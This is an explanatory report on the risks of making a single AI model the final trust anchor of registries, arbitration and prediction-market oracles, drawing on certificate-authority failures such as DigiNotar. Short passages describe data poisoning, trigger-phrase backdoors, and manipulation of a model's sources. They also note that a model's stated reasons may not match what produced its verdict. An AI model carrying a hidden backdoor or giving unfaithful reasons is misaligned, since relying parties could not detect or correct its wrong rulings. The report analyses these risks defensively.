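# Risks of making a single AI model the trust anchor of public verification systems

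## What is a trust anchor, and what changes when it is an AI model?

A verification system decides whether a claim counts as true or valid, with consequences for people who did not choose the decider. A land office runs one when it accepts or refuses a deed, as does a purchasing agency when it rules on whether a bid met the conditions. A web browser also contains one, which checks many times an hour whether the site it has connected to is the one in the address bar. The system's relying parties are the people and institutions that act on the outcome, such as the bank that lends against the deed or the customer who types a password into the site.

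A trust anchor is the component of a public verification system whose output everyone accepts without further proof. Every such system has one, because each check relies on another and the series must end somewhere. The anchor may be an official, an office or a cryptographic key. It can also be an AI model, if a law or a contract makes the model's verdict final.

Engineers who work on digital certificates define the term most precisely. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines a trust anchor as "an established point of trust" from which a certificate user starts checking, and adds that it usually rests on the authority of some person, office or organization. He also asks authors to restate the definition whenever they use the term, because some mean a key, some the organization that holds it, and some a certificate. Housley, Ashmore and Wallace (2010), in *Trust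 Anchor Format*, define it as an authoritative entity, represented by a public key and data that limits what the entity has authority over. The definition that carries over best to other fields is in *RFC 9718*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. There, a trust anchor is an entity for which trust is "assumed and not derived", and the decision to trust it happens outside the system that relies on it.

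Checks inside the system therefore cannot show that the anchor deserves to be the anchor. Shirey calls a component "trusted" when the system's security depends on that component operating flawlessly. The term describes the component's role in the system, so a badly run office can be "trusted" in this sense just as a well-run one can.

### From a browser to a root authority

Signing keys come in pairs, one private and one public. The holder keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign files. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made with the private key and that the file has not been altered since. A public key does not show whose it is, so a signed file called a certificate ties it to a name. A certificate authority is the organization that signs the certificate, after checking that the applicant controls the name.

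Let's Encrypt is one such authority. In one chain that it currently offers by default, an intermediate authority called YR1 signs a website's certificate, Root YR signs YR1's certificate, and ISRG Root X1 signs Root YR's certificate. The root keys stay offline, and the intermediates do the daily signing.

When a browser connects, the server sends these certificates along. Cooper (2008), in *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile*, lays down how to check them, and with this chain the procedure runs roughly as follows:

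1. The browser starts with the name and public key of the trust anchor, ISRG Root X1, which it already holds.
2. With that key it checks the signature on the certificate of Root YR. It also checks that the certificate names ISRG Root X1 as its issuer and that today's date falls within the period of validity.
3. It takes the public key out of that certificate and uses it to check the certificate of YR1 in the same way.
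4. It takes the key of YR1 and checks the website's certificate. It then compares the name in that certificate with the address the user asked for.

In Cooper's notation, a path has *n* certificates (three here). The subject of certificate *x* must be the issuer of certificate *x* + 1, for every *x* from 1 to *n* − 1. The trust anchor must have issued certificate 1, and every certificate must be valid at the time in question.

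The browser may also need to know about revocation, which means withdrawing trust from a component and telling relying parties to stop accepting it. An authority might revoke a certificate because someone has stolen its private key. In the method Cooper describes, the authority regularly publishes a signed, dated list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates. The browser may not learn of a revocation for an hour, a day or a week, depending on how often the authority issues the list. Online queries are faster, but the browser has to trust the service that answers them.

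This procedure does not test ISRG Root X1 itself. Its certificate is self-signed, meaning the key inside the certificate matches the key that signed it, so the signature adds no outside evidence. Cooper's procedure leaves that certificate out of the path and treats the trust anchor as an input, whose selection is "a matter of policy".

Google sets the policy for which trust anchors Chrome accepts. Its *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) describes how an authority gets onto the browser's list of accepted roots, its root store, and how it can be removed. Google removes roots whose keys are more than 15 years old, so ISRG Root X1, whose key Let's Encrypt generated in June 2015, is due for removal in 2030. Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla keep their own root stores under different rules, and the lists differ. Users can add or delete entries, though few ever look at the lists.

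A valid chain establishes only that a certain key belongs to a certain name. A shop with a valid chain may still fail to deliver the goods.

### Breakdown, error and capture

A single point of failure is a component whose breakdown stops the whole system. On 8 May 2026, Let's Encrypt discovered that some of its new intermediate certificates lacked a required field, and it stopped issuing certificates while it fixed the problem. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that issuance resumed at 21:03 UTC, after about two and a half hours. Anyone who requested a certificate during that time could see that they had not received one. Websites could keep using the certificates they already had because those still complied with the rules, according to Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026).

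A single point of trust is a component whose dishonesty or error, even while it runs normally, makes the whole system wrong. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority, Fina CA, signed twelve certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without asking Cloudflare, the network company that uses the address for a service millions of devices consult to find websites. Nothing stopped working, and no alarm went off. Any device with Fina in its root store, the list of authorities it trusts, had reason to accept the certificates as genuine. Devices using Microsoft's root store trusted Fina by default. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare reports no evidence that anyone abused the certificates and admits that it should have noticed them much earlier. A spare server would not prevent this kind of failure, because it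 only helps when a component stops working.

Fina told Cloudflare that it had made the certificates for internal testing and had entered the addresses wrongly. If so, this was an accidental failure. Capture is control of the verdicts by a party with an interest in them, whether gained by stealth, office or law. Erwin and Wilson (2020), in *Continuing to Protect our Users in Kazakhstan*, reported for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that internet providers in Kazakhstan were telling customers to install a root certificate from the government. A customer who did so gave that root the same standing as ISRG Root X1, which would let its holder intercept and decrypt traffic between the browser and a website. Mozilla, Apple, Google and Microsoft blocked the certificate. Every signature under the government's root would have passed the check without any flaw in the cryptography, because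 the check does not depend on who holds the anchor.

### A key, a proof checker and a language model

Trust anchors differ a good deal in what people can find out about them. Useful questions are whether people can specify correct behavior, whether the component gives exactly the same result when rerun, and whether a person can inspect its internal workings.

When the trust anchor is a signing key, the relying party's part is mechanical. *Trust Anchor Management Requirements* (Reddy and Wallace, 2010) describes the relying party as verifying a signature with the anchor's public key and enforcing the limits attached to that key. Cooper specifies the procedure precisely enough that a programmer may use any algorithm that reaches the correct result. The same certificates, date and settings yield the same answer on every machine that follows the standard. Anyone can read the rule and the certificates,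 but even when the keys work to specification, as Fina's did throughout, a signature doesn't show who had access to the private key that day or whether the signer had checked anything first.

A proof checker comes closer to judging content. Lean is a programming language in which people, and increasingly AI systems, write mathematical proofs as code. Lean is large and complicated, but relying parties don't need to trust most of it, because a small program called the kernel checks every step of a finished proof against fixed rules of logic. The Lean project (2026) also encourages outsiders to write their own kernels, since a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would have caught alone. Lean maintains a public list of checkers, including ones written in C++, Rust, Haskell, C# and assembly language. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) proves parts of a kernel correct, which is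 possible only because "correct" has an exact meaning here. The work also uncovered a soundness bug, a flaw that lets a false statement pass the check.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparently complete disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple procedure on whole numbers. The disproof, made with AI assistance, exploited another bug in the kernel. According to the project's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it three days later to a short proof of "False", a statement that no sound checker may accept. The developers pushed a fix an hour after his report. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, the independent checker nanoda did not share the bug, although Kumar had shown that one crafted proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. So even two small checkers can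 be wrong at once, but nobody had to argue about whether the kernel was wrong, because a proof of "False" settles that.

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next fragment of text is. It produces an answer by repeating this step. Its behavior comes mainly from its weights, which are billions of numbers learned in training rather than rules written by programmers.

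Nobody can specify which deeds such a model should accept as genuine the way Cooper specified path validation. If somebody could, a registry would run that rule and would hardly need the model. People can specify the form of the answer and measure how often the model agrees with experts on old cases. The correct answer to a new case may emerge later, for example when a forger confesses, or it may never emerge. There is usually no equivalent of a proof of "False" to show that the model was wrong.

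Whether a model gives the same output each time it receives the same input depends on how it is run. Operators often let the software choose each fragment of text partly at random, in proportion to the computed likelihoods. They can switch this off, but two runs may still differ because a server processes many requests together, and tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic can depend on the load. Exact repetition is achievable if the weights, software, hardware and grouping of requests are all fixed. Even then, two claims that differ only in an irrelevant phrase are different inputs and may get different verdicts.

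Anyone can download and inspect the weights of an open-weight model, though often not its training data. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so outsiders see only its inputs and outputs. Even with the weights, researchers can trace only some of what the model computes, which is not enough to determine how it will rule on a given deed. The model can also give reasons for its verdict, but it generates those reasons by the same process, and they may not match what actually produced the verdict.

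| | Signing key | Small proof checker | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it settles | Whether the holder of the private key signed this file | Whether each step of a proof follows the rules | Whether a claim counts as true |
| Can people specify correct behavior? | Yes for the check; the signer's judgment lies outside it | Yes, and Carneiro proved parts of a kernel correct | Only the form of the answer and the score on known cases |
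| Does it repeat exactly? | Yes | Yes | Under tightly fixed conditions |
| Can a person inspect it? | The rule and the certificates, but not who used the private key | Yes, a specialist can read the program | The numbers, if the weights are open; their meaning only in part |

The model also takes over the job of the adjudicator, the component that issues the verdict. With the other two, the adjudicator is separate from the trust anchor. On the web, for example, the adjudicator is the browser's checking code, and ISRG Root X1 is only the point from which it starts. Where a model's verdict is final, the model is both adjudicator and trust anchor.

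This affects how anyone can limit the anchor. Housley and colleagues point out that a thief who steals an anchor's private key is still bound by the constraints attached to the anchor, such as a restriction to certain names, wherever relying parties enforce them. A registry could similarly put ordinary code around a model to let through only "accept" or "reject", and only for certain types of claim. But the model itself processes an instruction to disregard the claimant's nationality, and the code around it can't easily check whether the verdict complied.

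### An invented registry

A hypothetical country runs a public registry that receives one million claims a year, or about 2,700 a day. One claimant wants a deed recorded as genuine, a builder wants a bid ruled valid, and a family submits photographs and receipts to show that a flood destroyed their house. The registry sends every claim to the same AI model, which returns "accept" or "reject" and a paragraph of reasons.

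The law requires the relying parties (banks, courts, insurers and the tax office) to act on the model's verdict. No second model or official checks the model's work. A Firefox user who distrusts a root certificate can delete it, and a mathematician who distrusts one Lean kernel can run another. The family with the flooded house can't switch to a different anchor, because the law sets the same one for everyone.

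### The layers behind a verdict

The law in this country names one model, but the verdict on the family's claim comes from several layers, and different people can change each layer.

| Layer | What it contributes | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text and examples from which the model learned | The developer that trains the model; its data suppliers; anyone who publishes text online that the developer later collects |
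| Weights | The learned numbers that determine how the model behaves | The developer, by further training; with an open-weight model, anyone can alter a copy, and whoever loads the file decides which copy runs |
| System prompt | The standing instructions that the operator gives the model before it sees any case | The registry's staff or their contractor; sometimes the developer or the host, which may add text of its own |
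| Serving software | The programs that load the weights, pass in the claim and turn the output into a verdict | The software's maintainers, the host and the registry's engineers |
| Information sources | The records, databases and web pages that the model consults about a claim | The bodies that keep the records; the authors of the web pages; the claimant, who writes the claim itself |
| Host | The machines on which everything runs | The company that owns them and its administrators; whoever has legal power over that company |
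| Update channel | The route by which new weights, software and prompts reach the registry | Anyone who can publish a release, and anyone at the registry who can approve one |

In this report, a maintainer is a person with authority to change and release a software project or a model. Widely used free software may have only one maintainer, a volunteer whom nobody at the registry has met. A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its victims through a component they already trust, such as an update from that volunteer's account.

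Some terms for tampering refer to particular layers. Data poisoning means placing material in the training data to change what the model learns. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. For example, a model might treat every deed normally except those that contain a certain phrase. Poisoned data can put a backdoor into the weights, but someone who controls the training or can alter the weights afterward has more direct ways to do it.

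Provenance and attestation are two kinds of evidence about the layers. Provenance is a signed record of where a file came from and how it was built, and the registry can check its signatures much as a browser checks a certificate. Attestation is evidence, usually from hardware, that particular software or weights were running. With both, the registry could show the family which file produced the ruling on their house and who released it, but not whether that file produces good rulings.

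## Where does one model already decide, and why do people want it to?

In late 2026, most public uses of AI give the model less authority than the hypothetical registry does. Models draft verdicts, advise on them or approve the easy cases, and a person usually makes the final decision, at least formally. The most detailed argument for removing that person comes from prediction markets, where people bet on real events and someone has to rule on what happened.

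### Arbitrators, fact-checkers and passport gates

Arbitration is a private alternative to court. Two parties agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling, called an award, and courts will normally enforce it. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association launched the "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) describes a procedure in which the parties first check the model's interpretation of their submissions. A human arbitrator then revises the result if necessary and issues the award. The association has since opened the tool to two-party, documents-only commercial disputes.

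Despite its name, the tool is advisory. Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025) reports that the AI produces a draft and a human decides. It also reports the association's expected savings, which start at 20–25% of the time and 35% of the cost. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* gives a larger time saving, from 60–75 days per case to 30–45. These figures were forecasts, because the tool had not produced any awards by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

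A human signature doesn't guarantee a human decision, though. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports on a Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. It raises the problem of detecting such reliance when the text contains no glaring errors. An arbitrator who signs every AI draft unread makes the AI's advice binding, and the parties may never find out.

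Fact-checking on X, the social network, is advisory too. Users can ask Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, whether a post is true. In July 2025, X began a pilot that let AI programs draft Community Notes, the corrections that appear under posts. The pilot's rules allowed a note to appear only if human raters who usually disagree with one another found it helpful.

Automated identity checks come closer to a binding verdict. An airport passport gate compares the traveler's face with the photo in the passport's chip. If it finds no match, the traveler goes to an officer, who can overrule it. If it finds a match, the traveler normally walks through, and no officer checks whether the match was wrong. But these gates use narrow face-matching models, and the question they decide has a definite answer that doesn't depend on interpreting a contract. Governments have shown interest in letting AI make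 broader judgments, most visibly Albania, which gave an AI system the title of minister in 2025.

### The voters whom a model would replace

A typical prediction-market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance. Traders call the person, group or system that decides the outcome the "oracle". At Kalshi, one of the big markets, company staff decide. Its rival Polymarket sends disputes on its international platform to holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA.

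In the first stage, anyone can propose an outcome and put down a deposit, and the outcome stands if nobody challenges it within a period of two hours to two days (Kota, 2026, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*). After a second dispute, the token holders vote, with one vote per token, and the losing side forfeits part of its stake to the winners (Devor, 2026, *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, Barron's).

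Most of these voters are anonymous, and nothing stops them from ruling on contracts in which they hold a bet, as Osipovich and Kessler (2026), in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, reported for the Wall Street Journal in May. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, summarizes what the Journal found in the blockchain records:

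- In most disputes, the ten largest wallets (accounts that hold the tokens) had more than half of the voting power.
- At least 60% of active voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts.
- In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome.

One person can own several wallets, so even fewer people may be in control. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* similarly reports that nine wallets hold nearly half of the votes. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes* also describes nine anonymous wallets with significant influence over the outcomes.

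Devor found conflicts of interest more often than the Journal did. In his random sample of 50 markets that had gone to a vote, 36 had voters with active bets, and all of those voters voted the way they had bet. This doesn't prove dishonesty, because a trader who honestly believes the answer is "no" will also bet and vote "no". One prominent voter, who goes by Scout, told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, replied to Devor that the conflicted votes had not changed any result. Polymarket added that only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a vote in the past year, and that the penalty for losing voters discourages dishonesty.

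That penalty falls on voters in the minority, whether or not they are wrong. It rewards honesty only if each voter expects the others to agree on the truth. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) doubts that they can in the cases that matter, since parties would tend to settle without a ruling if the answer were obvious. In a $12 million contract on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026, voters seem to have watched each other and Polymarket at least as closely as the evidence. Trump told reporters that he had talked to Xi, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. Devor recounts that a voter with about 10% of the votes announced a "yes", and the market's odds of "yes" climbed as high as 96.5% without any new reports of a call. Then Polymarket published a clarification that credible reports did not agree, dozens of voters switched, and the contract resolved as "no".

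Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a $345 million contract on peace with Iran stalled in June over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent". The contract settled as "yes". According to an analyst's count cited by CTech, the seven largest holders had 50.3% of the vote, and all reportedly voted "yes". Kota explains that UMA's security depends on corruption costing more than it could earn. In May, however, all UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million. The safety margin looks thin, even though comparing that value with the $345 million contract makes an attack look cheaper than it would be. A contract's headline figure usually counts all the trading in it, and buying half the tokens would drive up their price.

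The clearest case of capture came in 2025, in a contract on whether Ukraine would sign a minerals deal with the United States. According to Gensyn, a single holder with more than a quarter of the tokens forced a "yes" although there was no evidence of a deal, and $7 million in bets settled on that result. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a July 2026 lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's whole process is open to manipulation.

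### Choosing the judge before the bets

In January 2026 Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposed replacing the voters with a language model. His essay for a16z crypto, *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, opens with a contract on Venezuela's presidential election that had more than $6 million at stake. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, so "official information" pointed to one outcome and the "consensus of credible reporting" to the other. Hall works with the research lab of a16z, a venture capital firm, and advises blockchain projects, so he is part of the industry that would build and sell what he proposes.

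The arrangement has four steps:

1. The creator of a contract writes the question and the criteria. The creator also names one model by its dated version, the exact prompt and the information sources the model can use.
2. The creator commits all this to a blockchain, a shared public ledger whose past entries nobody can quietly change.
3. Traders inspect the arrangement before they bet. "If they don't like the setup, they don't trade," Hall writes.
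4. When the contract ends, the named model runs with that prompt, consults the sources and returns a verdict, which determines who gets paid.

Hall judges any such mechanism by four criteria, starting with resistance to manipulation. He argues that an attacker can't bribe a model whose weights are already fixed. The attacker would have to corrupt the sources or poison the training data long in advance, and Hall expects both to be more expensive and less certain to work than bribing a voter. This protection works best with an open-weight model, because anyone can check the model file against a fingerprint on the ledger. With a closed model, the ledger holds only a name, so traders must trust the developer not to change the weights.

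Hall's standard for accuracy is that the mechanism gets most cases right most of the time. He expects models to meet this standard because they are improving quickly, but he gives no measurements.

His strongest argument is that a trader can read the model's name, the prompt and the list of sources before risking any money, and that nobody can change the rules halfway through. This makes the process more transparent than UMA's voting. But a trader who has read the prompt still does not know how the model will apply it to a disputed election.

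The fourth criterion is neutrality, meaning that the model owns no tokens and has no bet on the outcome. Gensyn, which is building its own AI oracle, defines an oracle as neutral if, given the true answer and the state of the world, its verdict doesn't depend on who has bet what. Gensyn's example of a neutral oracle is a potato. Any fixed process that uses no information would also qualify, so neutrality is of little use without accuracy. The definition also leaves out the person who writes the prompt, who may well have a bet.

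Hall concedes several limits. A model may misread an article, invent a fact or apply the criteria inconsistently. Adversaries may plant stories in the outlets named in the prompt, much as someone allegedly edited an online map to win a bet about Ukraine. They could also, in theory, poison the training data. And if every contract has a different judge, traders can't easily compare contracts, and the money spreads thinly across them. Hall proposes experimenting on low-stakes contracts and then converging on a few well-tested defaults. That would help trading, but it would also mean that the same model decides many contracts.

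He also wants people to decide which models to trust and what to do when a model gives an obviously wrong answer. This is hard to reconcile with his promise of "no discretionary judgment calls", because declaring an answer obviously wrong is one. The model's mistakes are final unless someone can make that call, in which case traders need to know who that person is and whether he or she has bet on the outcome.

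Hall's design remains a proposal. Smith (2026), in *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets*, reports that Polymarket is testing a rebuilt system with "modular oracles". An oracle built as a separate module should be easier to replace with a model, but a modular design does not amount to a plan to do so.

### How often single models get it right

The best-known accuracy figures come from Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*. Chainlink sells oracle services, so it has an interest in good results. The study is undated, but its latest reference is from January 2025. The company gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, web pages about 1,660 Polymarket outcomes and compared its answers with how the markets had settled. The model got 89.3% right and about 178 wrong. It almost never failed on sports, but it had trouble with counting and chronology, such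 as whether Elon Musk had posted about Dogecoin more than three times in a month.

Kota also cites a figure of about 90% for UMA's own bot, OOTruthBot, at roughly half a cent per question. He does not give the model or the sample behind the figure, so it is hard to compare with Chainlink's.

In spring 2026, Kota tested three models separately on Kalshi questions that had closed since May 2025. That same spring, Wen, Zhou and Huang asked five models to rule only on Polymarket contracts that traders had disputed (*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, 2026).

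| | Chainlink | Kota | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,660 Polymarket outcomes, in markets with over $100,000 of trading | 1,189 Kalshi questions | 259 disputed Polymarket markets |
| What counts as right | Polymarket's settlement | Kalshi's settlement | UMA's final resolution |
| Single models, overall | 89.3% | 81.2–82.4% | 71.4–89.6% |
| Sports | 99.7% | 92.2% | not broken down |
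| Politics | 84.3% | 76.2% | not broken down |
| Cryptocurrency | 85.0% | 67.8% | not broken down |

Kota's category figures are for whichever single model did best in that category. They look even weaker compared with a program that always answers "no", which would have scored 59% across all his questions. The setup may have held the models back, since each question got one search with a fixed template and at most ten sources. It's unclear which OpenAI model he tested, because he names GPT-5 Nano in the text but GPT-4o in the results tables.

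The figures from Wen and colleagues measure agreement with UMA, not accuracy. If token holders with a conflict of interest settle a contract wrongly, a model that settles it correctly is marked wrong. An agreement rate of 90% suggests that a model could do the voters' job much as they do, at far lower cost. It can't show that the model would do the job better, which is the improvement UMA's critics want.

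The newest model in these tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and much stronger models are now available. They would probably score higher, especially when the evidence is clear and the task is to count or order events. It's less clear that they would be better at interpreting a word like "permanent", because the contract may not contain an answer.

With an error rate like Chainlink's, the invented registry would wrongly decide 107,000 of its million claims each year. Its true rate could be much lower or much higher, because it judges deeds and flood damage rather than football results.

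### Is it enough to be predictable?

Hall's reply to all such figures is that the model "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable". Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and traders know that the model wrongly says "no" to one in ten events that happened but never says "yes" to one that didn't. The chance of a "yes" verdict is then 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. Traders will pay 54 cents for the contract instead of 60, so on average the model's errors cost them nothing.

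Even in a market, a model's predictable errors can mislead people who never agreed to let it decide, such as readers of a newspaper that wrongly reports a price of 54 cents as a 54% chance of the event. Hall himself complains that bad resolution turns prices into "a murky mix" of the real odds and guesses about the ruling. A model with predictable errors produces the same mix, although anyone who knows the error rate can correct for it.

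It is also unclear that traders could know in advance how a model will rule. Wen and colleagues put each dispute to each model three times. Qwen Max, a Chinese model, gave the same answer every time in 96% of cases, while GPT-4o did so in only 64%. Predicting an answer is harder than repeating it, because traders have to do it before the event has happened. In a second experiment, the researchers asked models to tell from a contract's rules whether it would end in a dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from later developments, not from the contract's wording. If so, traders would have to price in how a model will respond to a situation that nobody has thought of yet.

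Predictable errors also help attackers. Gensyn warns that concentrated, learnable patterns of error make an oracle cheap to attack, because an attacker can plan around them before placing a bet.

The argument fails altogether for people like the family with the flooded house. They didn't choose the model and have no price to adjust, and the flood has already happened. If the registry's model reliably rejects one in ten genuine flood claims, an economist can budget for that error rate, but the rejected families still get nothing. Higher payments wouldn't help them, because the money would go only to families whose claims the model accepted. A rejected family needs a correct verdict on its own claim, or some way to show that the verdict was wrong.

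Arbitration falls between the trader's case and the family's in how much choice people have. Mayer Brown (2025) quotes an official of the association as saying of the AI Arbitrator that "no one can force you to do it". Two building firms with lawyers can indeed refuse it. But the association expects the tool to spread to consumer and employment cases, according to Bloomberg Government, and Law360 expects companies to start writing AI arbitration into their contracts. A customer or new employee usually gets the arbitration clause as part of a standard form. If that form also included consent to an AI arbitrator, they could refuse only by giving up the purchase or the job.

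## What happened when other single points of trust failed?

No public registry has relied on a single model long enough to show how that arrangement fails. The best evidence comes from older systems, especially certificate authorities, whose failures investigators and browser makers have documented in detail.

### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a venture of notaries. Browsers everywhere accepted its certificates. It also supplied certificates for Dutch government websites and issued electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. The security firm Fox-IT investigated its collapse, first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch interior ministry. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gives Fox-IT's final account.

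On 17 June 2011 an intruder got into two DigiNotar web servers that ran outdated software. The servers that issued certificates were in a separate part of the network with no direct connection to the internet, and the intruder needed two weeks to reach them through other machines. The first false certificate dates from 10 July. Investigators identified 531, covering 53 names that included Google, Skype, Facebook and the CIA. The true number may be higher, because the intruder compromised all eight issuing servers and tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar kept on those servers.

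DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July, when a routine automatic test that had stopped working came back into service and found that issued certificates didn't match the office records. The intruder created another 124 certificates the next day. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it could find, hired a security firm and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the intrusion, but it had missed a certificate that was valid for every address ending in google.com.

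In August someone used that certificate to intercept traffic between Google and people in Iran. Browsers checking whether the certificate was still valid sent queries to DigiNotar from 298,140 internet addresses, and about 95% of the queries came from Iran. The address count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since several people can share an address and some older browsers didn't check. The attacker could probably read the victims' email, and could then have used it to reset their passwords on other services.

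DigiNotar's server returned "good" for about 654,000 of these queries, as the standard prescribed. It treated any certificate not on its revocation list as good, even one that DigiNotar had no record of issuing. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, the company began treating any certificate missing from its records as revoked.

The attack came to light through a check that didn't depend on DigiNotar. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities that could issue certificates for Google's sites. DigiNotar wasn't on it, so Chrome showed a warning about a certificate that a browser without such a list would have accepted. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted the warning on a Google help forum.

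Browser makers reacted within days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for removing DigiNotar completely and permanently: DigiNotar had known about false certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, nobody could say how many existed, and attackers were already using them. Earlier that year another authority, Comodo, had reported false certificates to Mozilla immediately, and Mozilla had blocked only those certificates.

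Mozilla at first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued for the Dutch state, because the government's security team believed that the intruder had not reached them. Mozilla dropped the exemption after the government audited DigiNotar and changed its mind. Even with the root deleted, a certificate could still pass if another authority had also signed for DigiNotar, so Mozilla (2011) added an explicit block on 6 September.

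The block nearly took most of the Dutch government's websites offline, according to DutchNews' *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (2011). Forstrom (2011), in *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*, announced that Microsoft would hold back its update in the Netherlands for a week, at the government's request, to allow time to replace certificates. Dutch users who didn't install the update by hand went without its protection for that week. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports that the government told citizens to go back to pen and paper. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. Van der Meulen (2013), in *DigiNotar*, argues that the problem became a disaster partly because oversight was weak and partly because there was no effective plan for limiting the damage.

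### Certificate Transparency

In 2011, usually only the victims of a false certificate saw it. Google could not look up which certificates other authorities had issued in its name. In *Certificate Transparency*, Laurie (2013) proposed fixing this by recording certificates in public logs that anyone can search and nobody can edit without detection.

transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* explains the procedure:

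1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft of it to one or more logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period.
3. The authority issues the certificate with the timestamps. Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari reject certificates that lack them.
4. Site owners, researchers and browser makers search the logs for certificates that should not exist.

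The logs are append-only, meaning that entries can be added but not changed or deleted. This relies on a Merkle tree. The log's software computes a short fingerprint of each certificate, combines the fingerprints in pairs, computes a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until only one is left, which the log's operator signs and publishes. Changing any old entry would change that final fingerprint, and outsiders who had saved the earlier version could prove the tampering. To show that a certificate is in a log of *n* entries, the operator needs to supply only about log₂ *n* fingerprints, or about 20 for a million entries.

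A log doesn't stop anyone from issuing a false certificate. It accepts a certificate without checking whether the name's owner asked for it, and the certificate may be in use before anyone reads the entry. The log also helps only if someone checks it. Fina's first certificate for 1.1.1.1 was about a year and a half old when outsiders told Cloudflare about the problem in September 2025.

The logs were more useful in the autumn of 2026, after attackers hijacked the registries that run the country domains of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa. Certificate authorities check that an applicant controls a domain, and the hijackers passed because they did control the domains at the time. The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) reports that the attackers obtained 12 certificates for Google and YouTube addresses. A search of the logs, which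 nobody could have run in 2011, found 32 unauthorized certificates in all, according to CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates*. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) says the Chrome team also used the logs to find and block certificates for other organizations.

Logs can also help rule out an attack. On 17 October 2026 a researcher reported that the private keys of eight intermediate authorities run by eMudhra, an Indian company, were so badly generated that anyone could work them out. The flaw dated from April 2025. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) reports that the logs contain no certificates from those intermediates in that period, so nobody could have used the keys against browsers that require logging. Many other programs don't require it, and whether the keys were used against them is still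 unknown.

### Symantec and Entrust

DigiNotar was small enough to remove in a week, though its removal caused problems in the Netherlands. Symantec was far bigger. Arkadiy Tetelman found that removing it would affect about 100,000 of the million most popular websites, including Tesla and Apple's iCloud (cited in Bramus, 2018, *Chrome 66 to Untrust Symantec-issued Certificates*).

Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) explains that Symantec had let several other organizations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about their security weaknesses. The Chrome team first proposed to start removing trust in Symantec's certificates in August 2017, but settled on a much slower plan after a long public argument.

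Entrust lost Chrome's trust after six years of broken rules and unkept promises to improve, according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), which doesn't allege a break-in. Entrust's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) replied that the company had misread a requirement and that its later errors were not security-related.

| Authority | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
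| Symantec | 19 January 2017 | A post on a public mailing list questions a set of certificates |
| | End of July 2017 | The Chrome team and others in the industry agree on a plan |
| | 1 December 2017 | Another authority, DigiCert, takes over; Chrome will not trust anything that Symantec's old systems issue after this date |
| | About 17 April 2018 | Chrome rejects certificates issued before June 2016 |
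| | About 23 October 2018 | Chrome rejects the rest, with a few exceptions |
| Entrust | 27 June 2024 | Google announces the removal |
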